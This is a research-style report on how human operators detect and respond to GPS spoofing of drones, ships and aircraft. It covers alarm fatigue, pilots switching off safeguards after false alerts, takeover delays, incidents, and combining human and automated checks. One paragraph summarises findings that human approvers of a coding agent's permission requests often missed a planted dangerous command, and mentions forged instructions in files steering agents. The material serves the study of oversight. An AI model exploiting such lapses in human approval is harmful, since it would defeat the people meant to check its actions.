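Recalling a drone can be worthwhile even when the attack the operator has confirmed is probably a false alarm, if a missed attack would do far more harm than a needless recall. At p = 1%, however, the operator would recall about 20 drones needlessly for each one under attack.

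Nobody has published the share of spoofing alerts that are real for drone operators, but the equivalent share for other aviation alarms can be very low when the danger is rare. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for en-route air traffic were nuisance alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts at a West African control centre over 11 months to be false. If spoofing alerts were that unreliable, only about 3% of the attacks that an operator with the Duke error rates confirmed would be real. Raising the detector's threshold might increase that percentage, but the detector would miss more attacks.

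### How people respond to unreliable alarms

The calculation assumes that operators check every alert equally carefully. After many false alarms, people tend to respond less often or more slowly, which psychologists call the "cry-wolf effect".

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered all the alarms or none.

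Matching is a poor strategy for somebody who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% are true and a person answers a random quarter of them, they make the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, but that higher accuracy is of little use if the alarms warn of collisions, because missing a true alarm does far more harm than answering a false one.

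Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used a simulated chemical plant to test how people respond to alarms they can check. Participants calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. In every condition, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, from about 5% to 82%, which raised the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90%.

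In the first of four experiments, 56 students received alarms they could not check. By the second half, students whose alarms were true 10% of the time responded to only about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time responded to almost all. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true at most half the time, 16 ignored over 90% of their alarms.

People may also respond late to alarms, which matters when a spoofed vehicle is moving away from its displayed position. Manzey and colleagues cite work from 1995 in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but were clearly slower when only 25% were.

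Ignoring alarms is an attractive habit because it can help operators do their other tasks better. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested a cockpit traffic display in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* and found that as false alerts became more common, student pilots complied with alerts less but did better at a task similar to controlling the aircraft.

A single false alarm may be enough to slow people's response to later warnings. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* describes a driving study in which people moved aside more slowly for an emergency vehicle if an earlier warning had been false. Drivers who had received two false warnings did no worse than those who had received one.

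Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, found that false alarms can remove the benefit of a warning. In the first experiment, 46 drivers watched dashboard camera clips that all contained a hazard. Beeps helped them locate it sooner, even when the beeps started a tenth of a second after the hazard appeared. In the second experiment, half the clips had no hazard and some of the beeps were false. The warnings did not make a new group of 48 drivers faster or more accurate at finding hazards, whether 80% or 50% of the beeps were true.

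A warning that is 80% accurate may still be useful. The drivers were about 93% accurate anyway, so there was little room for improvement, and they had no other task to do. Song and Wolfe also cite simulator studies in which imperfect warnings helped drivers brake sooner. Some of the studies that found no loss of compliance included eight false alarms or fewer, whereas Song and Wolfe's had at least 20.

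### When people keep checking

Manzey and colleagues found that the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared once participants could check an alarm against reliable data. In their second experiment a check took about eight seconds, during which participants could not work on the orders. They still checked most alarms, even when nine out of ten were false. Making the check longer changed little, but adding a third task brought the effect back:

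| Experiment | Participants | Time for a check | Usual response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | Ignore |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Check |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Check |
| 4 (extra task) | 60 | About 8 seconds | Ignore |

Paradoxically, participants in the second experiment made the right decision on 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, but on 82% when 70% were true. People with the more reliable alarms often obeyed them without checking, and so accepted some false ones. But careful checking reduced output. When no more than half the alarms were true, participants completed about 19% fewer orders than those in the first experiment, who couldn't check.

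Checking the chemical plant's data always showed whether an alarm was real, whereas the Duke participants were wrong after about one check in five. Operators who find their own checks unreliable may see less point in making them. The students also received alarms at least every few minutes, and usually far more often, so the experiments can't show what people do after months of occasional false alerts.

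Evidence from working air traffic controllers also goes against a simple cry-wolf effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

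Controllers watch the radar whether or not an alarm sounds, so they routinely use independent evidence. A drone pilot who opens a camera view only after an alert has access to such evidence but isn't in the habit of using it. The chemical plant results suggest that this pilot would keep checking unreliable alerts under a moderate workload but start to ignore them under a heavy one. A pilot responsible for dozens of drones could easily be that busy during widespread interference.

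### False terrain warnings on real flights

Spoofing can set off false alarms. An aircraft's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's GPS position with a stored map of the ground, so a false position can trigger a warning to pull up when no high ground is near. EASA lists these false warnings among the common symptoms of spoofing. Hunt reports in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that the warnings have increasingly alarmed crews on commercial flights near conflict zones.

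IFALPA (2025), the international federation of airline pilots' associations, warns that spoofing may lead crews to make violent manoeuvres they don't need, or leave them without a warning when the ground is close. A later IFALPA bulletin adds that spoofing may introduce errors into the system that warns of collisions with other aircraft.

These terrain warnings are false, but they are good evidence of interference. A crew that dismisses one as a glitch may be right that the aircraft is safe and still overlook the spoofing that caused the warning.

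An industry workgroup studied the problem in 2024, and ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, hosts a summary of the group's concerns. The group worried most about the terrain warning system, which does not work correctly after spoofing even if genuine GPS signals return. The group called the number of false alerts "astounding" and described an "increasing normalization of risk". Pilots have learned over decades to trust terrain warnings, but crews who hear false ones on every trip through a region may hesitate when one is true.

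The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) advises pilots to inhibit the system's look-ahead function at cruise altitude, if their procedures allow it, to prevent false alerts. This is sensible while the aircraft is far above any mountain, but the crew needs the function again during the descent. They must remember to restore it, and it may still be unreliable when they do.

### Three attacks on Airbus pilots

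Smith and colleagues measured how far false alarms can push pilots towards switching off a safeguard. Their 30 Airbus A320 pilots faced false terrain alarms and false collision alerts as well as the false glide path, each in a separate simulated flight of about half an hour.

| Attack | First response | Later response |
|---|---|---|
| False terrain alarms | 20 aborted the first landing | 12 switched the system off |
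| False collision alerts | 29 obeyed the instructions | 26 reduced the alerting, 11 of them to standby |
| False glide path, no alarm | 26 aborted the first approach | 25 of those 26 no longer trusted the glide path |

The terrain alarm was triggered by a simulated false radar measurement of the aircraft's height and did not depend on GPS. It sounded when the aircraft was 450 to 500 feet above the ground on approach to Birmingham. The 20 pilots who broke off the approach did so quickly, at 404 feet on average. They described the decision as automatic, since the procedure for a terrain alarm leaves pilots little to decide.

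Ten pilots landed on the first approach despite the alarm. Seven of them had identified it as false, and five said that good weather allowed them to disregard it. Of the 20 who made a second approach, 11 switched the warning system off, eight landed with the alarm sounding, and one broke off again and switched the system off on the third approach.

Most of the 12 who disabled the system were confident of their position relative to the ground and found the alarm distracting. Their confidence was probably justified, because the land around the airport was broadly flat and some of them knew it. Smith and colleagues warn that disabling the system could be dangerous in mountains or at an unfamiliar airport.

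The collision alerts caused more trouble. The system has three modes. Full mode orders pilots to climb or descend, traffic-only mode warns of nearby aircraft without giving orders, and standby mode does neither. Some pilots said they receive an order to climb or descend at most once a year, whereas the simulator was programmed to produce ten alerts in a single flight.

On average, pilots obeyed 4.5 orders before they switched the system to traffic-only mode. Those who then switched it to standby did so after an average of 2.8 more traffic warnings. By the end of the flight, 15 pilots had the system in traffic-only mode and 11 had it in standby. Of the four who left it in full mode, three suspected that the alerts were false but thought it too risky to lose the orders, and the fourth did not know that the simulator offered another mode.

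Most pilots worked out that the other aircraft were not real, because they moved strangely, appeared far too often, and were invisible to air traffic control. One pilot described a "crying wolf" effect, in which crews begin to disbelieve a system that they must still obey. Unlike the students, who could ignore unreliable alarms, the pilots had to follow the system's orders, so they switched it to a mode that did not give any.

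The false glide path set off no alarm for pilots to silence. They aborted their first approach at a mean height of 930 feet, about 1.1 miles from touchdown. At the usual descent rate of 700 feet a minute, that left about 80 seconds before landing. The heights varied widely (standard deviation 236 feet) because many pilots recognised the problem only when the runway lights came into view. Once they distrusted the glide path, they could choose another way to land, whereas pilots have no comparable substitute for the collision system.

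### Right about the alarm, but without the safeguard

A pilot who recognises an attacker's collision alert as false may switch the system to standby, which leaves the aircraft without automatic protection against a real collision. If the pilot also suspects an attack, the case would count as a successful detection. Measuring only how often operators recognise attacks would therefore miss this harm.

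Reducing the alerting can be reasonable. If real orders come once a year at most, the chance of needing one in the next 20 minutes is tiny, while each false order means a steep climb or descent and distracts the pilot from flying. However, this assumes the risk of a real collision is unchanged. Six pilots in the experiment made additional manoeuvres to avoid the phantom aircraft, such as leaving their planned altitude, which made them more likely than usual to meet real traffic. All six had also reduced the alerting by the end, so they had less help avoiding that traffic.

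The same thing could happen to a spoofing detector. An attacker who cannot evade it might be able to trigger it repeatedly until the operator mutes it. Even if the operator keeps checking alerts, the extra false ones make it less likely that an attack the operator confirms is real.

Switching off only part of a warning system probably limits the damage. The 15 pilots who stopped at the traffic-only setting no longer received false instructions but could still see warnings of nearby aircraft. The workgroup's advice on terrain warnings is similarly limited to one function during one phase of flight. For a drone, the equivalent might be a setting that displays alerts but prevents them from triggering an automatic landing. The operator would also need a reminder to restore the full function, because the reason for disabling it may no longer apply once the vehicle leaves the transmitter's range.

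Pilots on a real flight might be slower to disable a safeguard. Each participant flew alone, without the second pilot who would normally share the work and question the decision. The simulator consisted of two gaming computers with general-purpose controls, and 26 of the 30 pilots felt at least somewhat limited by the simulation. All the pilots faced the attacks in the same order, so the earlier attacks may have made them quicker to become suspicious during the later ones.

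Smith and colleagues argue that pilots who knew the study concerned cyber-attacks were probably more alert than usual, which would make the results a best case. That is plausible for recognising an attack. But knowing this could also have made pilots more willing to disable a safeguard, because someone who expects false alarms has less reason to fear that an alarm is real. All 30 pilots said they would respond to the collision alerts in the same way in a real aircraft. For the terrain alarm, 27 said the same, and the other three said they would abort the landing.

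### Approval prompts for software agents

People who supervise software agents face a related problem. A coding agent may read forged instructions in a file or web page, and a request for approval gives its user a chance to stop the resulting action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop looking closely at what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are probably harmless. But when researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated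 classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to support making the classifier the default, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. The comparison with vehicles is also imperfect, because the dangerous command was in plain view and the agent would have waited for an answer, whereas a drone operator must look elsewhere for evidence while the drone keeps flying. A permission request also differs from an alarm, since it appears for routine actions even when nothing has looked suspicious.

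## Taking over a spoofed vehicle in time

An operator who has identified an attack still has to regain control before the vehicle comes to harm. Meanwhile the false position keeps moving, and the autopilot keeps correcting for it. The distance the vehicle strays is the speed of the false drift multiplied by the whole delay:

distance = drift speed × (time to notice + check + decide + command + recover)

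Suppose the operator takes 47 seconds to notice something odd, about the average for the student pilots Durieux and colleagues tested. Checking takes another 30 seconds, deciding and sending the command take 5, and the vehicle responds at once. If the vehicle drifts at 5 metres a second, it strays 410 metres in those 82 seconds, including 235 metres before the operator notices anything. If the operator is busy with other vehicles, the delay is longer and the vehicle strays further.

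### Fast drifts and slow ones

If the operator notices a slow drift as soon as a fast one, a drift of half a metre a second carries the vehicle only 41 metres in the same delay. But the operator may take longer to notice it, because after 47 seconds the vehicle would be less than 24 metres from its displayed position and the camera view might still match the map.

It is more realistic to suppose that the mismatch becomes visible only when the gap reaches some distance D. If the operator notices it immediately and needs R seconds for everything else, the total is

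distance = D + drift speed × R

With D at 100 metres and R at 35 seconds, the results are:

| Drift speed | Time until the mismatch is visible | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 20 seconds | 275 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 200 seconds | 118 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 17 minutes | 104 m |

In a fast attack, the vehicle strays off course mostly while the operator is responding, so quicker checks and commands help. In a slow attack, nearly all of the deviation builds up before the operator can see anything wrong, so only better evidence helps. Even an operator who reacted instantly to a slow attack would be too late to keep a ship off a rock 50 metres from its route.

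Cars have much smaller margins. A car drifting sideways at half a metre a second would cross a lane marking 0.9 metres from its side in 1.8 seconds.

### Measured takeover times

Most measurements of takeover time come from drivers of automated cars and start at the car's takeover request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), defines takeover time as the interval from that request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an analysis of 520 cases with a mean of 2.72 seconds, although the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers need far longer than the mean, so a car that allows only the average time will leave them too little.

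Much of this research used simulators. In 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, drivers needed an average of 1.14 seconds to take over, perhaps because they were already watching the road.

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites research in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice to take over, but most safely with seven. Too much notice can also do harm, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. In the road tests that *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes, two cars gave drivers only about half a second's notice before leaving their lane.

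If a spoofed car issues no takeover request, its driver must first notice a problem and check it, so published takeover times cover only the last part of the response.

Remote operators of ships seem to need longer. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites first results from highly automated inland vessels suggesting that takeovers take more than 20 seconds even in simple situations. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulator experiment in which 32 gamers and navigators had either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. Each participant first handled an event that the automation had detected, then one they had to detect themselves. They performed worse with 20 seconds, with three vessels instead of one, and without decision-support software.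 Monitoring passively for half an hour instead of five minutes had only a minor effect.

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) found that available time affected takeovers more than task complexity, advance warning, boredom or experience did. The two papers share several researchers and tested similar factors, so they may not be independent evidence.

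Operators who are not at the controls need minutes to take over. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 ship's masters how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation after a call from a junior officer (*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, September 2025). The average was 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and the longest answer was 10 minutes. More experienced masters did not report shorter times. A false drift of 5 metres a second would carry a ship 870 metres in 2.9 minutes.

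These times are recollections, and they include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a console would avoid. But that operator might lack a colleague to explain the problem. In their most stressful emergencies, the masters rated the officer's handover as ineffective in 1 of 37 cases and the bridge's alarms and messages as ineffective in 11.

Operators can get better at controlling a vehicle with practice. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed remote driving on Las Vegas streets and found that drivers braked, accelerated and steered less harshly as they gained experience.

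### What the operator can switch to

An operator who rejects the satellite position can fall back on the vehicle's inertial sensors, but the position error then grows with time:

error = e₀ + u·t + ½·b·t²

Here e₀ is the position error at the moment of the switch, u the error in the estimated velocity, b a constant error in the measured acceleration and t the time since the switch. If b is 0.01 metres per second squared and the other two errors are zero, the position is wrong by 18 metres after one minute, 450 metres after five and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Better sensors have a smaller b.

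After an attack, e₀ and u are unlikely to be zero. In the first example, the inertial system could start with an error of 410 metres. If the navigation filter had also included the false drift in its velocity estimate, another 300 metres would build up in the first minute. Switching off GPS therefore stops new false data but leaves these errors in place. The operator also has to correct the starting point, for example with a position recorded before the attack or a recognised landmark. Camera matching can provide continuing corrections over recognisable ground.

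Isolating the false signal is difficult in an airliner. Ramsey Faragher told a conference in Munich in 2025 that GNSS interference commonly contaminates up to 30 other aircraft systems, Inside GNSS reported. A crew that stops using the GPS position may therefore still rely on instruments that receive it. The Allied Pilots Association, which represents American Airlines pilots, wants a switch that stops erroneous GPS signals from reaching other systems, and procedures for reverting to inertial navigation alone or to ground beacons.

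A drone that uses GPS to hold its position will follow the false drift, even if the operator makes it hover to gain time. Without GPS, a drone may hold its height but drift with the wind. In a 13-knot wind, it could drift at about 6.7 metres a second, faster than the attack in the first example.

Remote operators of ships also need time to take over. Christensen and colleagues built a system that uses an AI model to interpret camera images and choose a cautious manoeuvre, or hold the ship's position, until an operator takes over. This can give the operator more time if there is a fire nearby, but it would help less during spoofing if the ship used satellite navigation to stay in place.

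Landing stops a drone from straying farther, but the ground below may not be safe. In March 2025, one of a swarm of 540 drones over Durham, England, climbed out of its permitted area because its position and altitude estimates were wrong. According to the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigation agency, its motors cut out automatically and it fell into a hedge 50 metres beyond the safety zone. Vibration, possibly from a worn motor, caused the wrong estimates, but spoofing could produce the same kind of error.

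An operator can fly the vehicle manually by video without relying on the false position, but needs a working camera, a fast link and recent practice.

### Why "return home" can fail

Many drones have a command that sends them back to their take-off point. The autopilot flies until the reported position matches the stored coordinates of home. If the attacker has added an offset b to the true position, the drone stops when

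true position + b = home, so true position = home − b

If the false position stays 410 metres off, the drone ends its flight 410 metres from home. If the offset keeps growing by 5 metres a second during a two-minute return, the error can reach 1,010 metres. *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), a manual from the avionics manufacturer Garmin, warns that a fully captured receiver can give misleading guidance for as long as the false signals last. The return command might still work if the drone soon left the transmitter's range and its receiver recovered the genuine signals.

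A drone that detects a conflict in its navigation data may not offer the command at all. AAIB's *DJI M600 Pro* (2020) describes such a case from December 2019, when a 12.8-kilogram drone was surveying a construction site at Wallsend in northern England. Interference made its compass heading conflict with the heading derived from GPS. The drone switched to a mode that held its height but not its position, and began to drift with the wind.

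The pilot pressed "return home" several times, but the command was unavailable. The drone disappeared behind trees within about ten seconds and hit the roof of a house 75 seconds after the error. Nobody was hurt. The radio link worked throughout, and the drone would have obeyed the joysticks, but the pilot never moved them.

Investigators did not find the source of the interference, and nothing indicates an attack. Some weeks earlier, the same pilot had landed the drone safely after a GPS problem caused the same change of mode. On that flight the pilot was already using the joysticks, whereas at Wallsend the drone was flying automatically. Neither the pilot nor the observer, who was also a pilot, had practised emergencies since training in 2018.

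### Link delay and loss

A remote operator sees the vehicle as it was a moment ago, and each command takes time to arrive. If the picture takes 0.2 seconds and the command 0.1, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second covers 4.5 metres during those delays, plus the distance it covers while the operator reacts. Those 4.5 metres matter when steering past an obstacle, though they are few compared with 410 metres of drift. *Guiding, not Driving* predicts that latency will remain a critical bottleneck for the foreseeable future.

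An operator can tolerate delay by giving the vehicle instructions and letting it steer. During spoofing, "pass to the left of that obstacle" can work if the vehicle's cameras are reliable, but "drive to this point on the map" will fail if the vehicle has the wrong position.

If the link fails completely, the operator can't override the vehicle, and it follows its preprogrammed fallback. Returning a drone home by GPS would be a poor fallback where spoofing is likely, particularly since the same attacker might also jam the link.

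### The drone lost off Singapore

On 19 February 2024, a six-rotor drone was flying a demonstration route 50 metres above the sea near Sentosa Island, Singapore, out of its pilot's sight. About eight minutes after take-off, one of its two satellite receivers sent the flight computer an impossible latitude of 130 degrees (the maximum is 90). According to *UAV, near Sentosa Island, Singapore, 2024*, a summary of the official investigation, an alert sounded and the drone hovered for five seconds so that the pilot could take manual control by selecting one command. The pilot didn't, and the drone began an automatic landing. Manual control was still available during the descent, but the drone came down on the water and sank.

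The pilot had almost 99 hours of experience, including nearly 16 on this type of drone, but had seen the error message only once, during a preflight check. The pilot reported being startled and not remembering the correct action until the drone was already sinking. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident ST Engineering Aerospace DrN-35LS, Monday 19 February 2024* adds that the pilot tried to take over but performed the wrong action. The instructions were on a separate laptop, and investigators thought a pilot was unlikely to find the right entry in five seconds.

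The investigators concluded that external interference was the probable cause, but they could not establish how it had produced the false latitude, so this is not a confirmed case of spoofing. It is still good evidence of how a takeover can fail after a successful detection. Because of the alert, the pilot did not have to notice the problem unaided, and the correct response was the same whether the cause was an attack or a fault. The pilot failed at deciding and commanding, which take only 5 of the 82 seconds in the first example.

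The manufacturer has since updated the software to check for invalid coordinates and to handle large disagreements between the receivers. Checking for invalid coordinates would not stop most spoofing, because spoofed positions usually have valid coordinates. Investigators recommended that the company flying the drone review which urgent actions pilots must memorise and consider more frequent refresher training.

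### Experiments on recovering from a cyber-attack

Researchers at the University of Virginia designed an experiment on how pilots choose a remedy. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) presents the scenario, in which malware changes a surveillance drone's waypoints and falsifies the ground display to hide the change. A detector called Sentinel alerts the pilot and suggests remedies. The pilot can restore the original waypoints, replace the navigation module, steer manually, land, call in another drone, abort the mission or ignore the alert. For some remedies, Sentinel predicts how much of the system will work afterwards and how many minutes recovery will take.

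Near an obstacle, a quicker but less complete remedy could be safer than a full repair, because the vehicle may keep straying during the repair. A vehicle straying at half a metre a second moves another 90 metres off course in three minutes.

The plan had 12 scenarios, three for each combination of attack or no attack with alert or no alert, so it could measure unnecessary recoveries as well as missed ones. SERC, an American systems engineering research centre, summarised the project in *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020). The summary includes the hypothesis that a pilot and Sentinel together choose better remedies than either would alone, but no figures to confirm it. The evidence for training is somewhat firmer, since Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which operators without dedicated training neither responded in time nor chose remedies reliably.

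### Overriding a healthy vehicle

According to Christensen and colleagues, the International Maritime Organization's draft code for autonomous ships requires that people be able to override the navigation system at all times. The override protects a ship when its automation fails, but it also lets an operator take control when the automation is working properly.

Changing flight modes can itself cause an accident. AAIB's *Malloy Aeronautics T150 (UAS registration n/a), on 27 June 2023* describes a drone that crossed the boundary of its permitted area under manual control and switched to automatic flight. The pilot reduced the throttle and switched back to manual. Because the throttle was low, the pilot lost control, and the drone hit the ground and was a total loss.

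This risk matters more when most alerts are false. In the earlier example, where 1% of alerts are real, operators make about 20 needless overrides for each attacked drone. If one override in 100 caused a crash, they would destroy about one healthy drone for every five attacked drones they tried to save. Practising the change of control would reduce that loss, as would a fallback that keeps the vehicle stable while the pilot takes over. The company that flew the Malloy drone instead stopped using the manual mode.

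## Operators and detectors compared and combined

Most vehicles could have both a detector and an operator. How often the operator would catch an attack that the detector misses depends on the kind of attack.

### Five kinds of attack

| Attack | What a detector can see | What an operator can see | Evidence on detectors | Evidence on operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt position jump | A position far from the predicted one, often with extra signal power | A jump on the map, then a camera view that doesn't match it | Measured with a rebroadcast signal | Measured only after an alert, otherwise inferred |
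| Slow drift | Small errors that add up in one direction, or a growing gap from an absolute reference | Almost nothing until the surroundings look wrong | Measured, mostly in simulation | One yacht crew, otherwise inferred |
| Forged alarm | The false signal behind the alarm, if the detector monitors that signal | An alarm that conflicts with the view outside or with other instruments | Inferred | Measured with pilots in simulators |
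| Falsified perception of objects | Sensor readings that are physically implausible | An altered sign, or an obstacle that the camera doesn't show | Measured for phantom objects in lidar data | Mostly inferred |
| Attack that also falsifies the operator's display | Nothing, if the detector reads the same false data | Inconsistencies within the display, or evidence from elsewhere | Inferred from Stuxnet's code | Measured only for conspicuous false data |

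Detectors have a clear advantage over operators against abrupt jumps because they compare every reading with a prediction, while operators can look away. The simplest detectors lose this advantage as attacks become subtler. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) rates checks on signal strength and similar measurements as suitable for coarse or overt attacks but ineffective against stealthy ones.

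Learned detectors can do better, but with trade-offs. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) presents one for autonomous cars that raised fewer false alarms than the other learned detectors in the same test. Another detector caught more of the attacks but took much longer. When the new detector ran continuously on a recording with two attacks, it confirmed both, but its false-alarm rate and average delay increased.

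Evidence on unprompted operators is more limited. *Safety vs. Security* (2019), an earlier paper by Smith and colleagues, describes an experiment with six kinds of attack on navigation and flight management systems, several of them in a single flight. Pilots identified most of the attacks, but noticing the first may have made them more alert to later ones.

For falsified objects, the best measurements are of detectors, not operators. *MirrorGuard* (2026) tests software that looks for phantom obstacles created with mirrors. In nine real recordings, the software removed 96.3% of the laser returns from the phantoms, and 98.3% of the returns it removed were false. In two ordinary drives behind another vehicle, it removed none of the 64,006 returns at object height in the car's path. These figures count laser returns, not attacks, and they don't show whether the software can reveal a real object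 that a mirror has hidden. Nobody appears to have asked remote operators to judge the same scenes.

If the attacker has falsified the operator's display, the detector's location matters more than its method. A detector on board the vehicle that examines radio signals could still recognise the attack, but its warning would have to reach the operator through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

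No published study appears to have tested a working detector and human operators on the same spoofing attacks. The Duke experiment used scripted alerts in place of a detector. In the ground-vehicle experiment by Gay and colleagues, the scenario determined when the sentinel missed an attack. SERC's project compared a pilot working with a detector to each working alone, but only on their choice of remedy.

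A direct comparison would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could run a detector on recorded flights, show the same flights to operators without alerts, and note which attacks each caught. They would also need flights without an attack to count false alarms.

### When two miss rates multiply

Suppose that a detector misses 20 attacks out of 100, and that an operator who checks all 100 also misses 20. If the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, the operator misses a fifth of the detector's 20, and only 4 attacks get past both. But if the detector's 20 misses are all slow drifts over open water, the operator may miss the same 20, and the second check adds nothing. In general,

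P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(operator misses | detector misses)

Multiplying the detector's and the operator's overall miss rates gives the share of attacks that both miss only if their errors are independent, meaning that the operator's miss rate on attacks the detector misses equals the operator's overall miss rate. The Duke miss rate of 22% can't be used for attacks the detector misses, because it covers only attacks with an alert.

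Most pairs of checks probably fall between the two extremes. A correlation φ can describe the overlap, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If both checks have a miss rate of m, then

P(both miss) = m² + φ·m(1 − m)

Studies in other fields give an idea of realistic values. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models judged whether images offered as legal evidence were fake. Across 999 images, people's correct answers correlated only weakly with those of any one model, whereas the models tended to be right and wrong on the same images. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a smaller difference when people and models judged AI-safety questions. With m at 20%, their correlations would have these effects:

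| Pair of checks | Correlation of errors | Attacks that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4% |
| Person and AI model, images | 0.26–0.34 | 8–9% |
| Person and AI model, safety questions | 0.41 | 11% |
| Two AI models, safety questions | 0.60 | 14% |
| Two AI models, images | 0.66–0.84 | 15–17% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 20% |

On these figures, a person is a better second check than another model, but the person and model together still let through at least twice as many attacks as multiplying their miss rates predicts. The correlations cover every kind of mistake, including false alarms, so they are only a rough guide to misses.

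They may also be too high or too low for spoofing, depending on the detector. A two-antenna detector relies on the direction of the signal, while an operator with a camera relies on the scenery, so there is little reason for them to fail together. Software that matches the camera image to a map complements that operator less well, because both need recognisable ground.

Errors can also overlap because the operator relies on the detector. Some of the officers in Gay's experiment relied too much on a sentinel that had not raised an alert. Asking operators for their judgement before showing them the detector's result would remove this cause of overlap, but some attacks would still be difficult for both to detect.

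People can also overestimate how much a second source adds. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "correlation neglect" for treating agreement between overlapping sources as independent confirmation. Suppose an operator's estimate of a ship's position is typically off by 20 metres and the software's by 10. If the errors are independent, the best weighted average gives the software's estimate four times the weight of the operator's and is typically off by about 9 metres. If one cause pushes both estimates in the same direction, the same average is off by 12 metres, which is worse than the software alone.

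In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were more likely to succeed on tasks where people outperform the AI. The review covered many kinds of work, so its average is weak evidence about any particular spoofing defence, but it is a good reason to test operators and detectors together as well as separately.

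### Acting on one report or waiting for two

A company with two checks also has to decide what happens when they disagree. Suppose that each check misses 20% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 10% of cases without one:

| Rule | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Misses, correlation 0.41 | False alarms, correlation 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use one check alone | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
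| Act if either reports an attack | 4% | 19% | 11% | 15% |
| Act only if both report an attack | 36% | 1% | 29% | 5% |

Acting when either the operator or the detector reports spoofing reduces misses but increases false alarms, and waiting for both to report it does the opposite. The more often the two make the same errors, the closer both rules come to the result of using only one of them.

In the Duke arrangement, an attack is caught only if both the detector and the operator report it, because operators checked only the drones with alerts. If a detector catches 80% of attacks and operators confirm 78% of those, the combination catches about 62%. Adding operators would therefore make the system miss more attacks but remove 84% of the false alerts. That can be worthwhile if needless recalls are expensive.

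Operators who also check vehicles that the detector hasn't flagged would catch some of the attacks it misses, but each extra check could produce a false alarm. An operator who checks six drones every ten minutes makes 36 checks an hour. At the Duke false-alarm rate of 16%, that operator would wrongly report an attack about six times an hour. Operators who expect few attacks would probably raise fewer false alarms, but they would also miss more real attacks.

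If only one check indicates an attack, the operator could take a minor, reversible step, such as checking again over more distinctive ground. The operator could save more disruptive actions, such as abandoning the mission, for cases where both checks indicate an attack or the vehicle is close to danger.

### Scheduled checks as a game

The scheduled checks that Elfar and colleagues designed don't depend on an alarm. To choose the route and the times, the software treats the mission as a game between the attacker and the drone:

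1. The drone plans its moves across a map of 10 by 10 squares, in any of eight compass directions. These moves determine its reported position.
2. The attacker can turn each move by at most one of those directions. If the drone tries to fly north, for example, the attacker can send it north-east or north-west, or leave it alone. The resulting moves determine the drone's true position.
3. The software prompts the operator to compare the camera image with the map. The chance of success depends on how easily a person could confuse the true position with the reported one.
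4. If the check succeeds, the drone corrects its position and starts a new stage of the mission. If it fails, the true position stays hidden.

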